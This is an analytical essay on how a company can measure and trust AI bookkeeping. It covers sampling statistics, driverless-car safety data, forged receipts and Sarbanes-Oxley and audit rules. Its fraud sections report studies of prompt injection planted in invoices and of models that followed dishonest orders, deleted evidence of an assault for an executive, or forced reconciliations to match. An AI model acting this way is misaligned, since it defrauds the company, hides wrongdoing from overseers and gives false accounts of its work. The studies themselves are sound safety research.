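Monetary-unit sampling is much weaker at finding amounts that are recorded too low. If the software records a $5 million bill as $5,000, the entry has about a 6 percent chance of being selected, whereas it would certainly have been selected at its true amount. The accrual missing from the ledger in COSO's example had no chance of being selected. To find such errors, the company has to sample from records the AI did not create, such as payments leaving the bank or statements from suppliers. The method is also poorly suited to detecting money laundering, where four cash deposits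 of $9,500 may matter far more than a $5 million payment between two well-known companies.

### Errors that come in groups

The bounds assume independent errors, but software that misreads one invoice from a supplier will often misread the next. Suppose a company checks 30,000 invoices, 100 from each of 300 suppliers, and errors on invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.1. Then if the software misreads one invoice, it has about a 10 percent chance of misreading any other invoice from that supplier, even if it misreads only one in several thousand overall.

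Survey statisticians correct for such grouping by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 30,000 invoices therefore provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones, and the bound after a clean record is about 0.11 percent instead of 0.01 percent. If *ρ* were 1, so that each supplier's invoices were either all correct or all incorrect, the 30,000 invoices would be equivalent to only 300 independent ones.

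Checking more invoices from the same suppliers hardly helps. With 300 suppliers and a correlation of 0.1, the record can never provide more information than 3,000 independent items would, however many invoices the company adds. A company with enough suppliers would learn slightly more by checking one invoice from each of 3,000 suppliers than by checking the 30,000 invoices above, with a tenth of the work.

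A clean record contains no errors, so it can't show how errors would cluster. To make the correction, the company has to estimate the correlation between errors from another source, such as an older version of the system or the current system's errors on similar work. A vendor who reports millions of clean transactions without saying how many suppliers, templates and companies they came from has left out the most important information.

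### New versions and new rules

A track record describes the system that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model or someone rewrites its instructions, the company has a different system with no record of its own. The old record is still some evidence about the new system, since most changes are meant as improvements and many affect only part of the work, but nobody can tell from the old errors how strong that evidence is.

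Frequent model updates can prevent a company from ever building a sufficient record. A company that checks 300 entries a month needs ten months without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. If the vendor updates the model every three months, each version gets at most 900 checks. Even if those checks find no errors, the company can only show that the rate is below 0.33 percent.

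The company could combine the records of all its versions. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, does this in its safety statistics, because splitting the miles by software release would leave too little data for each. The combined figures show whether its service has been safer than human drivers so far. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, Waymo uses separate tests with their own acceptance criteria. A finance department that combines versions also needs to test each new one separately, because a clean record of 30,000 entries may include only 1,000 from the newest model.

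Accounting has an advantage here because a company can run last year's invoices through the new model without endangering anyone. If people have already verified 30,000 answers and the new model's answers differ on 200, someone only has to examine those 200. But the rerun can't show how the new model handles a tax rule that didn't exist last year. A rule change also makes the track record of an unchanged system weaker evidence, since every old entry was correct under a law that no longer applies.

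All these bounds also assume that future invoices resemble past ones, which fails if someone deliberately creates an invoice to fool the system.

### One model at many companies

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious bookkeeping failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, there are about ten every year, and a year with 50 almost never happens. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the failures come from a flaw in it, there may be no failures for decades and then 1,000 in one year. The average is ten a year in both cases, but auditors, lenders and tax authorities can cope with ten bad sets of accounts far more easily than with 1,000 at once.

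A flaw of this kind can also stay hidden in a very large record. If each of the 1,000 companies checks 3,000 entries and finds nothing wrong, the vendor can advertise three million clean entries, which would put the bound at one error in a million. But the thousandth company's record mostly repeats what the first 999 showed. If the flaw appears only when a tax rate changes mid-month, and that hasn't happened yet, the three million entries contain no evidence about it.

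Driverless cars show the effect of a shared flaw. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, but the pause still applied there because the cars ran the same software as those in other cities.

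Because the cars shared software, one repair could also fix them all, which isn't possible with human drivers or clerks. A company benefits from this only if it can stop the software quickly and keep the books some other way until the repair arrives. An auditor who tests the accounts with the client's own AI model is worse off, because the same flaw could affect both the entry and the check.

### Errors that nobody has found

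A record of no errors may mean only that nobody looked hard enough. When a trial reports no harm from a drug, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The bound can be adjusted for errors that checkers miss. If they find only a share *d* of the errors, the upper bound after a clean record rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *d*). With a detection rate of 60 percent, 3,000 clean entries give a bound of 0.17 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and the company would need 5,000 to get back to 0.1 percent. If the checkers do no better than the online workers who caught 31 percent of errors that depended on reporting rules, the bound for 3,000 clean entries is about 0.32 percent. So a company should have its best people verify a small sample thoroughly before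 paying for a quick check of a large one.

Delay has the same effect. A tax authority may question a return years after the company filed it, and it never examines most returns. Companies sometimes restate accounts from several years earlier. If only one in five of the errors in last year's returns has been found, *d* is 20 percent, and 3,000 returns without a known error put the bound at 0.5 percent. By the time the rest appear, the company will probably be using a different model.

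In money laundering, nobody knows *d*. A bank can have experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of cleared alerts, but a competent launderer may fool them too, and there is no list of the launderers who got away. With 3,000 clean alerts, the bound is 0.2 percent if the investigators would find half of the cases and 1 percent if they would find one in ten. The bank can't tell from its own data which figure is closer.

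Companies also tend to check the wrong entries for this purpose. Suppose an AI system posts 9,000 entries by itself and sends 1,000 doubtful ones to a reviewer, who finds 50 errors. The company can't use those 50 errors to estimate the error rate among the 9,000 entries that nobody checked. If it then picks 300 of the 9,000 at random and finds them all correct, it can estimate that the error rate among the 9,000 is below 1 percent, which still allows for up to 90 errors.

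Another common mistake is to measure the AI's accuracy from the final ledger while people are still correcting its entries. In the earlier example, the AI got 2 percent of 10,000 entries wrong, and the analyst's review reduced that to about 1 percent. The error rate in the ledger would therefore be about half the AI's own. If a company removed its reviewers because of that lower rate, the number of errors in the ledger would roughly double.

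### The record of driverless cars

The best-documented attempt to prove that a machine makes fewer serious mistakes than people involves self-driving cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the same formula as for 3,000 clean entries, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

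That is the easiest case. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 11 billion miles and about 500 years to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. If they were 5 percent safer, it would need 215 billion miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove, before the cars went on sale, that they caused fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers.

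Ten years later, the evidence on injuries is much better than those figures suggested, mainly because the improvement is far larger than 20 percent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that a larger difference in performance takes fewer miles to show. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. It reports a 95 percent reduction in crashes with at least one serious injury.

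These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have put an earlier version through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

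Deaths are the most important comparison, but after ten years Waymo says it still has not driven enough miles to make it. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

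An independent study has confirmed the general result for less serious crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that is not yet peer reviewed, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026), they would have had about 200. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

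Waymo's results also vary by city. According to ConsumerAffairs, its crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A city that relied on the 68 percent average could be seriously wrong about its own streets, just as a company that relied on an AI's average accuracy could be wrong about its foreign invoices.

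Teoh and colleagues had to do a lot of work to make the comparison fair, because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. They started with 977 incidents and removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car that a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 percent of them. They warn that reading every description will not be sustainable as the number of cars grows.

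Yet crashes are easier to count than accounting errors. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, and a federal order requires the company to disclose it. A wrong accrual may leave no trace, and a money launderer whom the software missed has no reason to report it. So finance departments have to look for errors by redoing a random sample of the work.

The choice of human benchmark made surprisingly little difference to Waymo's results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Accounting lacks a stable human benchmark, because human accuracy on month-end tasks seems to depend heavily on who does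 them and under what conditions.

Waymo's cars can also send a request for information to a person at a remote centre when they meet an unusual situation. The record therefore shows how the cars perform with human help available, but it can't show how they would perform without it.

Other evidence can shorten the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's miles without failure. Nobody would build a car without other reasons to think it safe, so the researcher and colleagues calculated how much the driving adds to those reasons. They found that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that how confident people can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

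Suppose, for example, that a company's earlier tests of its AI accounting system leave two equally likely error rates, 0.01 percent and 0.5 percent. A system with the higher rate would almost never get 1,000 entries right in a row, so after 1,000 clean entries the company can be 99 percent sure that the rate is 0.01 percent. But if a rate of 0.1 percent was just as likely as the other two, the same record makes it only about 71 percent sure. The shorter test works only if the company had good reason to rule out the 0.1 percent rate.

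### Holding people to the same standard

Advocates of AI can fairly reply that nobody has ever asked this much of human reviewers. No controller makes a new clerk post 3,000 entries without an error before trusting the clerk with the ledger, and few companies know what share of errors their reviewers catch. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association similarly complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record.

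Being stricter with software than with people is partly justified, because a flaw in a popular model can affect a thousand companies, while a clerk's bad habit affects only one. This is a reason to limit how much depends on one model, but it doesn't show that human review works. A company that requires proof that its AI is accurate, but not that its reviewers are, could easily keep the worse process.

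A fairer test gives both processes the same kind of entries and has the same people check the results without knowing which process produced them. Concealing the source matters because, as the Illinois CPA Society's account showed, auditors can think less of identical work when AI was involved. The number of entries needed depends mostly on how much the error rates differ. If the AI alone gets 0.2 percent of entries wrong and the existing process gets 1 percent wrong, testing about 1,200 entries per process would detect the difference four times in five. If the AI gets 0.8 percent wrong, the test would need about 28,000 entries per process for the same chance of detecting it.

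A company might not need the AI to be better, since dropping review also saves money. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test for such cases, which checks only whether the new method is worse by more than a small, agreed margin. If both processes have a true error rate of 1 percent, showing that the AI is no more than half a percentage point worse requires running about 4,900 entries through each. With a margin of 0.2 points, it requires about 31,000. Managers should agree on the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that their preferred process meets.

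A company that already has people reviewing the AI's work can compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer by checking only the entries the reviewer changed. Both processes start from the same output, so their results differ only in those entries. In the earlier example of 10,000 entries, the analyst corrected 120 errors and spoiled about 20 correct entries. An expert who examined those 140 changes would learn that review had removed about 100 errors, without looking at the other 9,860 entries. The expert would not learn how many errors both processes missed, which matters for deciding whether either is good enough but not for choosing between them.

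The same count works for the break-even rule, because the benefit of a review depends on *p* × *d*, the share of reviews that correct an error, so the company doesn't need to know *p* and *d* separately. For a routine entry with a $500 loss and a $2 review, review costs more than it saves if fewer than 0.4 percent of reviews correct something, even before counting wrongful overrides. If 750 reviews in a row produce no useful correction, the upper bound on that share is 3/750, or 0.4 percent, and the company has good evidence that it can stop reviewing those entries for accuracy. One reviewer can gather that evidence in about three days.

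For a $5 million entry that costs $200 to review, the corresponding share is 0.004 percent, and it would take 75,000 reviews without a useful correction to show that review is wasteful. At ten entries a month, that would take 625 years. Reviewing all ten costs the company about $2,000 a month.

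## Fraud, manipulated documents and improper instructions

An AI system's track record measures its accuracy on past invoices, nearly all of which came from suppliers who wanted it to read them correctly. A forger wants the system to fail and can choose what to send. Suppose the imaginary company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and its AI system handles 99.99 percent of the honest ones correctly, making about one error a month. But the system misreads invoices forged in one particular way and pays them all. Someone who discovers this sends 20 such invoices a month for $900 each, and the company loses $18,000 a month.

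The accuracy figure would barely show the fraud. Even if someone recognised all 20 forgeries, the system would have made 21 errors on 10,020 invoices and would still be 99.8 percent accurate. If nobody recognised them, they would count as correct payments. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analysed 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. If this forgery lasted as long, it would cost the company $216,000.

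A longer record doesn't solve the problem. If a share *qᵢ* of honest invoices follows pattern *i*, and the system gets a share *eᵢ* of those wrong, its measured error rate is the weighted average, Σ *qᵢeᵢ*. A pattern that no honest supplier uses has a *q* of zero, so it adds nothing to the average even if the system gets it wrong every time. The forger looks for the pattern with the highest *e* and sends only that one. Processing thirty thousand honest invoices without an error puts an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the average error rate, but doesn't limit the forger's success rate.

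Ending review can also raise the error rate. The break-even rule assumes that *p* stays the same when review ends, but an employee who learns that nobody checks bills below $1,000 has a reason to submit a fraudulent one for $900. If a company measured *p* while reviewers were still checking those bills, it may be higher once they stop.

### False documents

Fraudsters are already adapting in this way when they file expense claims. AppZen, which sells software that checks receipts, found no AI-generated images among the fake receipts it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8 percent, according to Accounting Today's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026). The figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees, worth $148,143 in total, or about $100 each. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says that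 fakes are still an extremely small share of all receipts, and that fraudsters deliberately keep them below the limits for automatic approval. AppZen has a commercial interest in raising alarm about fakes, and it can count only those it catches. But the amounts fit his explanation, and a dishonest employee can use a published approval limit to decide how much to claim.

Human reviewers may miss most good forgeries. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI agents to change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents. This produced 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they were forged. They returned 132 judgments and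 marked 115 files as clear. They correctly identified a change in only 14 of the 132 cases (10.6 percent).

All 14 concerned numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The researchers had knowingly left these mistakes in. Reviewers reported such a problem in 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside the file, but in only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare one file with another. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch. They also complained that some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same flaws.

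Three reviewers are far too few to estimate what loan officers would catch. The test also included no unaltered files, so it can't show how often reviewers would reject honest ones. The researchers' company, Scam.ai, works on forgery detection. Still, the pattern is informative because the only check that worked was comparing numbers, which software does faster and more thoroughly than people. If a forger makes the numbers consistent, that check would fail too, and the company has to ask the bank or supplier that supposedly issued the document, using contact details from another source. A clerk or an AI agent could send that question.

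Invoices can also contain text meant to influence the AI agent that reads them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. A clerk would probably find such a sentence odd and show it to someone. The danger depends on what the agent can do. Planted text can cause a wrong entry if the agent only copies the amount into a form, or a theft if it can also change a supplier's bank details and release payments.

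*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often manipulative messages succeed against AI agents in finance. The researchers built 31 simulated workflows, including lending, payments and anti-money-laundering checks, with databases that the agents could change. The workflows contained 107 weak points modelled on real regulatory violations, and the researchers tried eight approaches on each. An attempt counted as successful only if it triggered the violation in the simulated system, not if the agent merely wrote something improper.

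The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7 percent against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. But an attacker can try again after a failure, and with Haiku 4.5, 26 percent of the weak points could be exploited by at least one of the eight approaches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average was slightly higher, at 7.4 percent, but only 21 percent of the weak points could be exploited. A company that chose between the two by the average would therefore pick the model that a persistent attacker could exploit in more places. Both models did worst in the compliance and anti-money-laundering workflows. Separate AI filters either missed many attacks or blocked too much legitimate business.

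These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist manipulation better. Yang and colleagues also used attack messages rather than doctored invoices, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often text planted in a document would work. The test does show that a model can be good at finance and still be easy to manipulate, a weakness that accuracy benchmarks in accounting would not detect.

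### Managers who order false entries

Even when the documents are genuine, a manager may order an accountant to record them incorrectly. At WorldCom, an American telephone company, the order came from the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. From late 2000, the fees WorldCom paid other carriers to transmit calls threatened its profit targets, and Sullivan wanted them to look smaller. Betty Vinson, an accountant at headquarters, objected at first and thought about resigning, but she made the entries. Many of them recorded the fees as assets instead of expenses. This is the same error as booking the forklift repair as equipment, but it was deliberate and involved billions of dollars.

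Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, exposed the fraud in 2002. Her team found very large entries with no supporting documents. She took the matter to the board's audit committee, although Sullivan had asked her to postpone the audit. Vinson pleaded guilty and spent five months in prison.

People prepared and approved the false entries at WorldCom, so having a person in the loop did not prevent the fraud. Cooper exposed it from outside the process because she could search the ledger, had a reason to do so and could reach the board without Sullivan's permission. But Sullivan needed several accountants to cooperate, and any of them might have refused or told someone. If an AI system prepares the entries, this protection depends on whether the system refuses.

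*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared how often people and AI models carry out dishonest orders. In one task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and they wrote instructions for an agent to report the rolls for them. When participants asked for the greatest possible lie, a six for every roll, the AI models complied about 95 percent of the time.

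The other task resembled a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it. Thirty-five percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money.

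Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. The most effective method was a strongly worded ban on misreporting that named the task and came at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty usually worked less well, although a company could write one once and use it for every task. In a fraud like Sullivan's, the user is the dishonest manager, so the company would have to add the ban automatically and prevent him from removing it.

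A manager may not need to ask for a lie. In an earlier part of the study, about 95 percent of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people instead controlled a simple program with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. A finance chief who tells an agent to find a way to meet the quarter's profit forecast is doing something similar. Sullivan had to ask Vinson for particular entries, which gave her something specific to object to.

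The experiments used small payments and strangers recruited online. Refusing didn't put the human agents' jobs at risk, as it would have Vinson's, so employees under pressure from their boss might comply more often than 25 to 40 percent of the time. But the participants didn't risk prison either, and that risk might make employees comply less often. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now.

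Tests of newer models give mixed results. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, and the chief executive hurts him, then orders the model to delete his messages. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model in January 2026. Twelve models deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, did so in nine out of ten. The other four never deleted any. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

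The scenario is extreme, and Rivasseau had told the models to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. But the results show that disobedience is possible and that the choice of model matters a great deal. They also show that a model's refusal of one improper request is weak evidence that it will refuse another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted the evidence, yet without added warnings it complied with 98 percent of the requests to lie about die rolls. Recording a false accrual is much more like misreporting a die roll than covering up an assault. Neither study included today's leading models, so a company that relies on an agent's honesty would have to run its own tests of that agent with improper accounting orders.

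Those orders will probably sound ordinary. In one test case from *AgentBoundary* (2026), an agent receives a request to add a $50,000 invoice to a budget record. The harmless version contains words such as "fabricated" but affects only an isolated test copy, while the harmful version uses the language of audit and review but changes the real record. An agent that reacted to suspicious words would refuse the harmless one. Sullivan likewise defended his entries with an accounting theory rather than describing them as fraud.

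### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent can break a rule even when everyone who instructs it is honest. An agent told to reconcile an account might force the two sides to match, as some did in Penrose's AccountingBench. People do this too, and in 7 percent of ACFE's cases the fraudster concealed the theft by forcing or altering a reconciliation.

Writing a rule into the agent's instructions is weak protection. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a purchasing agent's instructions stated that environmental regulation required certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. Twelve models obeyed this rule between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. Some treated it as binding however it was worded, some only when worded as a command, and others only when the costs and benefits favoured it. Pressure from employees could make an obedient agent break the rule or a disobedient one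 follow it.

An accuracy test would miss many of these violations, because an agent can pay the right amount to the right supplier without having the authority to pay it. Human approval helps only if the agent can't act without it. The company therefore needs limits that the agent can't bypass. For example, the bank can reject any payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval, and the ledger can refuse entries to a closed month. These limits apply segregation of duties to software. They work equally well whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed planted text or obeyed a dishonest manager, provided the manager can't change the limits alone.

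### How frauds come to light

Most of the checks described so far involve documents and entries, but tips are the most common way companies learn about fraud. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases in ACFE's report, compared with 15 percent for internal audit and 13 percent for management review. Examining documents and reconciling accounts each uncovered about 5 percent. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent.

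The 43 percent figure only partly supports keeping human review, because tips don't usually depend on a person approving invoices. The warehouse worker who knows that nobody repaired the forklift can report it whether a clerk or an AI system processed the bill, and customers can report fraud either way. But a clerk who handles a supplier's invoices every week may notice that the supplier never seems to deliver anything, and a company that replaces the clerk loses that possible source of tips. ACFE's figures don't show how many tips came from people in such jobs.

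People also notice things about their colleagues that never appear in the ledger. In 84 percent of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. That percentage is easy to overrate, because investigators looked for signs after they knew who was guilty, and many honest employees would probably show one too.

The direct evidence for software is also good. Organisations that monitored their data for signs of fraud had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those that didn't. Management review had almost the same association, with medians of $84,000 with it and $186,000 without. Neither comparison proves that the control reduced the loss, because organisations with one control tend to have others. The report also covers only discovered frauds that a fraud examiner chose to submit. Investigators worked on these cases between January 2024 and September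 2025, so it contains little evidence about companies where AI agents keep the books.

Fraud by senior people is the hardest to deal with. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible, compared with $50,000 for an ordinary employee, and the fraud took 23 months to detect instead of eight. Executives are also the most likely to decide how an AI system works, which alerts it raises and who sees them.

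### Which human checks software can replace

Software has advantages against fraud. An AI system can compare every invoice with every other, whereas a clerk who checks a sample may never see the two that share an invoice number. Software also lacks personal motives for fraud, such as debt, bribes or resentment of a manager. A company can make it record every document it reads, instruction it receives and entry it changes. At WorldCom, a search for large additions to assets without supporting documents would have flagged the false entries within days, if someone whom Sullivan didn't control had read the results.

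An AI agent has no personal motives for fraud, but the people around it still have theirs. ACFE found a median loss of $324,000 when three or more people took part in a fraud and $55,000 when one person acted alone. An executive who once needed three accomplices may now need only an AI agent that follows instructions. Agents can also remove evidence. Most of those in Rivasseau's test did so, using permissions they had been given. A log is therefore useful only if neither the agent nor the executives can alter it and someone independent reads it.

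Software can therefore replace the clerk who compares invoices with purchase orders, looks for duplicates, checks that account numbers agree across documents or examines receipts for signs of editing. It can probably also replace a second approver who sees only the same documents as the first. The company loses little by taking people off these checks, because they are slow and, judging by the evidence from loan files, not very good at them.

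It still needs people who can find out what happened outside the records. Someone has to confirm that the forklift works, and someone has to receive tips, judge whether an accusation is credible and question the accused. A person who doesn't benefit from changes to the agent's limits should have to approve them. An internal auditor with Cooper's access to the board should test the executives' entries, including those that an agent made on their orders.

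A small number of random checks is also worth keeping. Suppose the company picks 5 percent of its 10,000 monthly invoices at random and confirms each one with the supplier. If this exposes a forgery 60 percent of the time, each forged invoice has a 3 percent chance of discovery. The forger who sends 20 a month then has a 46 percent chance of being discovered in the first month (1 − 0.97²⁰) and a more than 99.9 percent chance within a year. At $10 each, the 500 checks would cost $5,000 a month, while the forgery costs $18,000. If the checkers only looked at the invoices and spotted one forgery in ten, the chance of discovery within a year would fall to about 70 percent. If they missed the forged pattern every time, as the software does, the chance would be zero.

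## What the law requires in financial reporting, audit and tax

Most legal duties in accounting, audit and tax require a person to sign the result but not to examine every item behind it, leaving the amount of checking to judgment. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 shortly after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sign for the accounts personally. A company that wants AI to post entries without review needs to know what those signatures commit the officers to.

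### What executives certify

Under section 302 of the Act, the two officers certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

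Section 302 requires the officers to review the report, which summarises the ledger, but does not require them to look at individual entries. They could hardly read them all, because large companies must file their quarterly reports within 40 days. An officer who read one entry a minute, day and night, would get through fewer than 60,000 of the imaginary company's 150,000 entries in that time.

Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the controls work and to publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give a separate opinion on the controls, though many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this second requirement.

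Section 906 adds a shorter certification that carries criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. An officer who honestly doesn't know that an AI system miscoded some repairs commits no crime under this section. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can sue over a false certification, seek fines and ask a court to bar the officer from running a listed company.

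An older law is more helpful to advocates of automation. Since 1977, companies that report to the SEC have had to keep controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager who approves the forklift invoice gives specific authorization. A written policy allowing software to post any repair bill below $1,000 that matches a purchase order would be general authorization. Congress later defined reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. Prudent people don't spend $3 to avoid a loss of $1.50, so this standard is compatible with the break-even rule, although the law contains no formula.

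### A control can fail when every entry is right

A duty to examine each entry can still come from the company's own procedures. Suppose they require a manager to approve every entry above $10,000, and the auditor finds no approval for three of the 40 entries tested. The control has failed, even if all 40 entries are correct. The company may replace manager approval with automatic posting and a monthly review of a sample, but it has to design and test the new control first, and disclose the change if it materially affects financial reporting. If managers stop approving entries just because the software seems reliable, the company is claiming a control that it no longer operates.

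Under the American audit standard, the severity of a control weakness also doesn't depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a good track record is not enough to show that a weakness is minor. Management must report a material weakness, and can't call its controls effective, if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

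Suppose the AI gets 1 percent of the ten very large entries each month wrong and nobody reviews them. The chance of at least one error among the year's 120 entries is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. If a $5 million error would be material and no other control would catch it, the company has a material weakness even in a year when all 120 entries happen to be right. With an error rate of 0.01 percent, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent, which many people would call remote. But the company would need centuries of its own records to demonstrate that rate, so in practice it has to have a person review those entries or add another control, such as a bank that refuses large payments without a second approval.

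The law leaves much more freedom for the routine entries. A few hundred wrong expense codes worth $50 each wouldn't make the accounts materially wrong unless the errors were all in the same direction. Management could rely on a sample, a comparison with the budget and limits on what the software may post, and the officers could sign in good conscience.

### Supervising and signing an audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies that report to the SEC. The audit firm signs the audit report and names the engagement partner in a separate public filing. The board's supervision standard requires the partner and senior team members to review the team's work to see whether it achieved its purpose and supports the conclusions. How closely they review it depends on the risk of material misstatement and on the knowledge and skill of the people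 who did it. The audit file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

A second experienced auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, then evaluates the team's significant judgments. The client can't use the report until this reviewer approves it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires that "a qualified person" give this second approval, so the PCAOB couldn't let software give it instead.

None of these people has to examine every transaction, though auditors must look for journal entries that suggest managers have overridden the controls, as Sullivan did at WorldCom. Software makes it possible to test every transaction. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, Ho, a former member of the PCAOB, says her new employer, Oath CPAs, tests all of a client's transactions instead of a sample. She calls the aim "machine checking machine", and an engagement partner,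 who must be a certified public accountant, signs the opinion. Oath charges 25 percent less than traditional firms, so she has a business interest in the method, but she also says her biggest concerns about it are invented output and automation bias.

The supervision standard fits Oath's method awkwardly because it assumes that a senior person reviews a junior person's work and adjusts the review to the junior's ability. An AI agent isn't a member of the team in this sense, so its work presumably counts as the work of whoever runs it. A partner can't review a million automated tests one by one, but can check that someone tested the software on transactions with known errors, that the software received complete data and that a person followed up the exceptions. A measured detection rate would be much better evidence for such a review than the partner's impression of a well-written summary.

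A new standard, QC 1000, may make firms collect more of this evidence. It is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, after a year's delay, and requires each audit firm to run a system of quality control, evaluate it annually and report the result to the PCAOB. The system has to cover the technology the firm uses in its audits. QC 1000 doesn't set a maximum error rate for AI, and a firm could satisfy it by selecting and testing its tools carefully.

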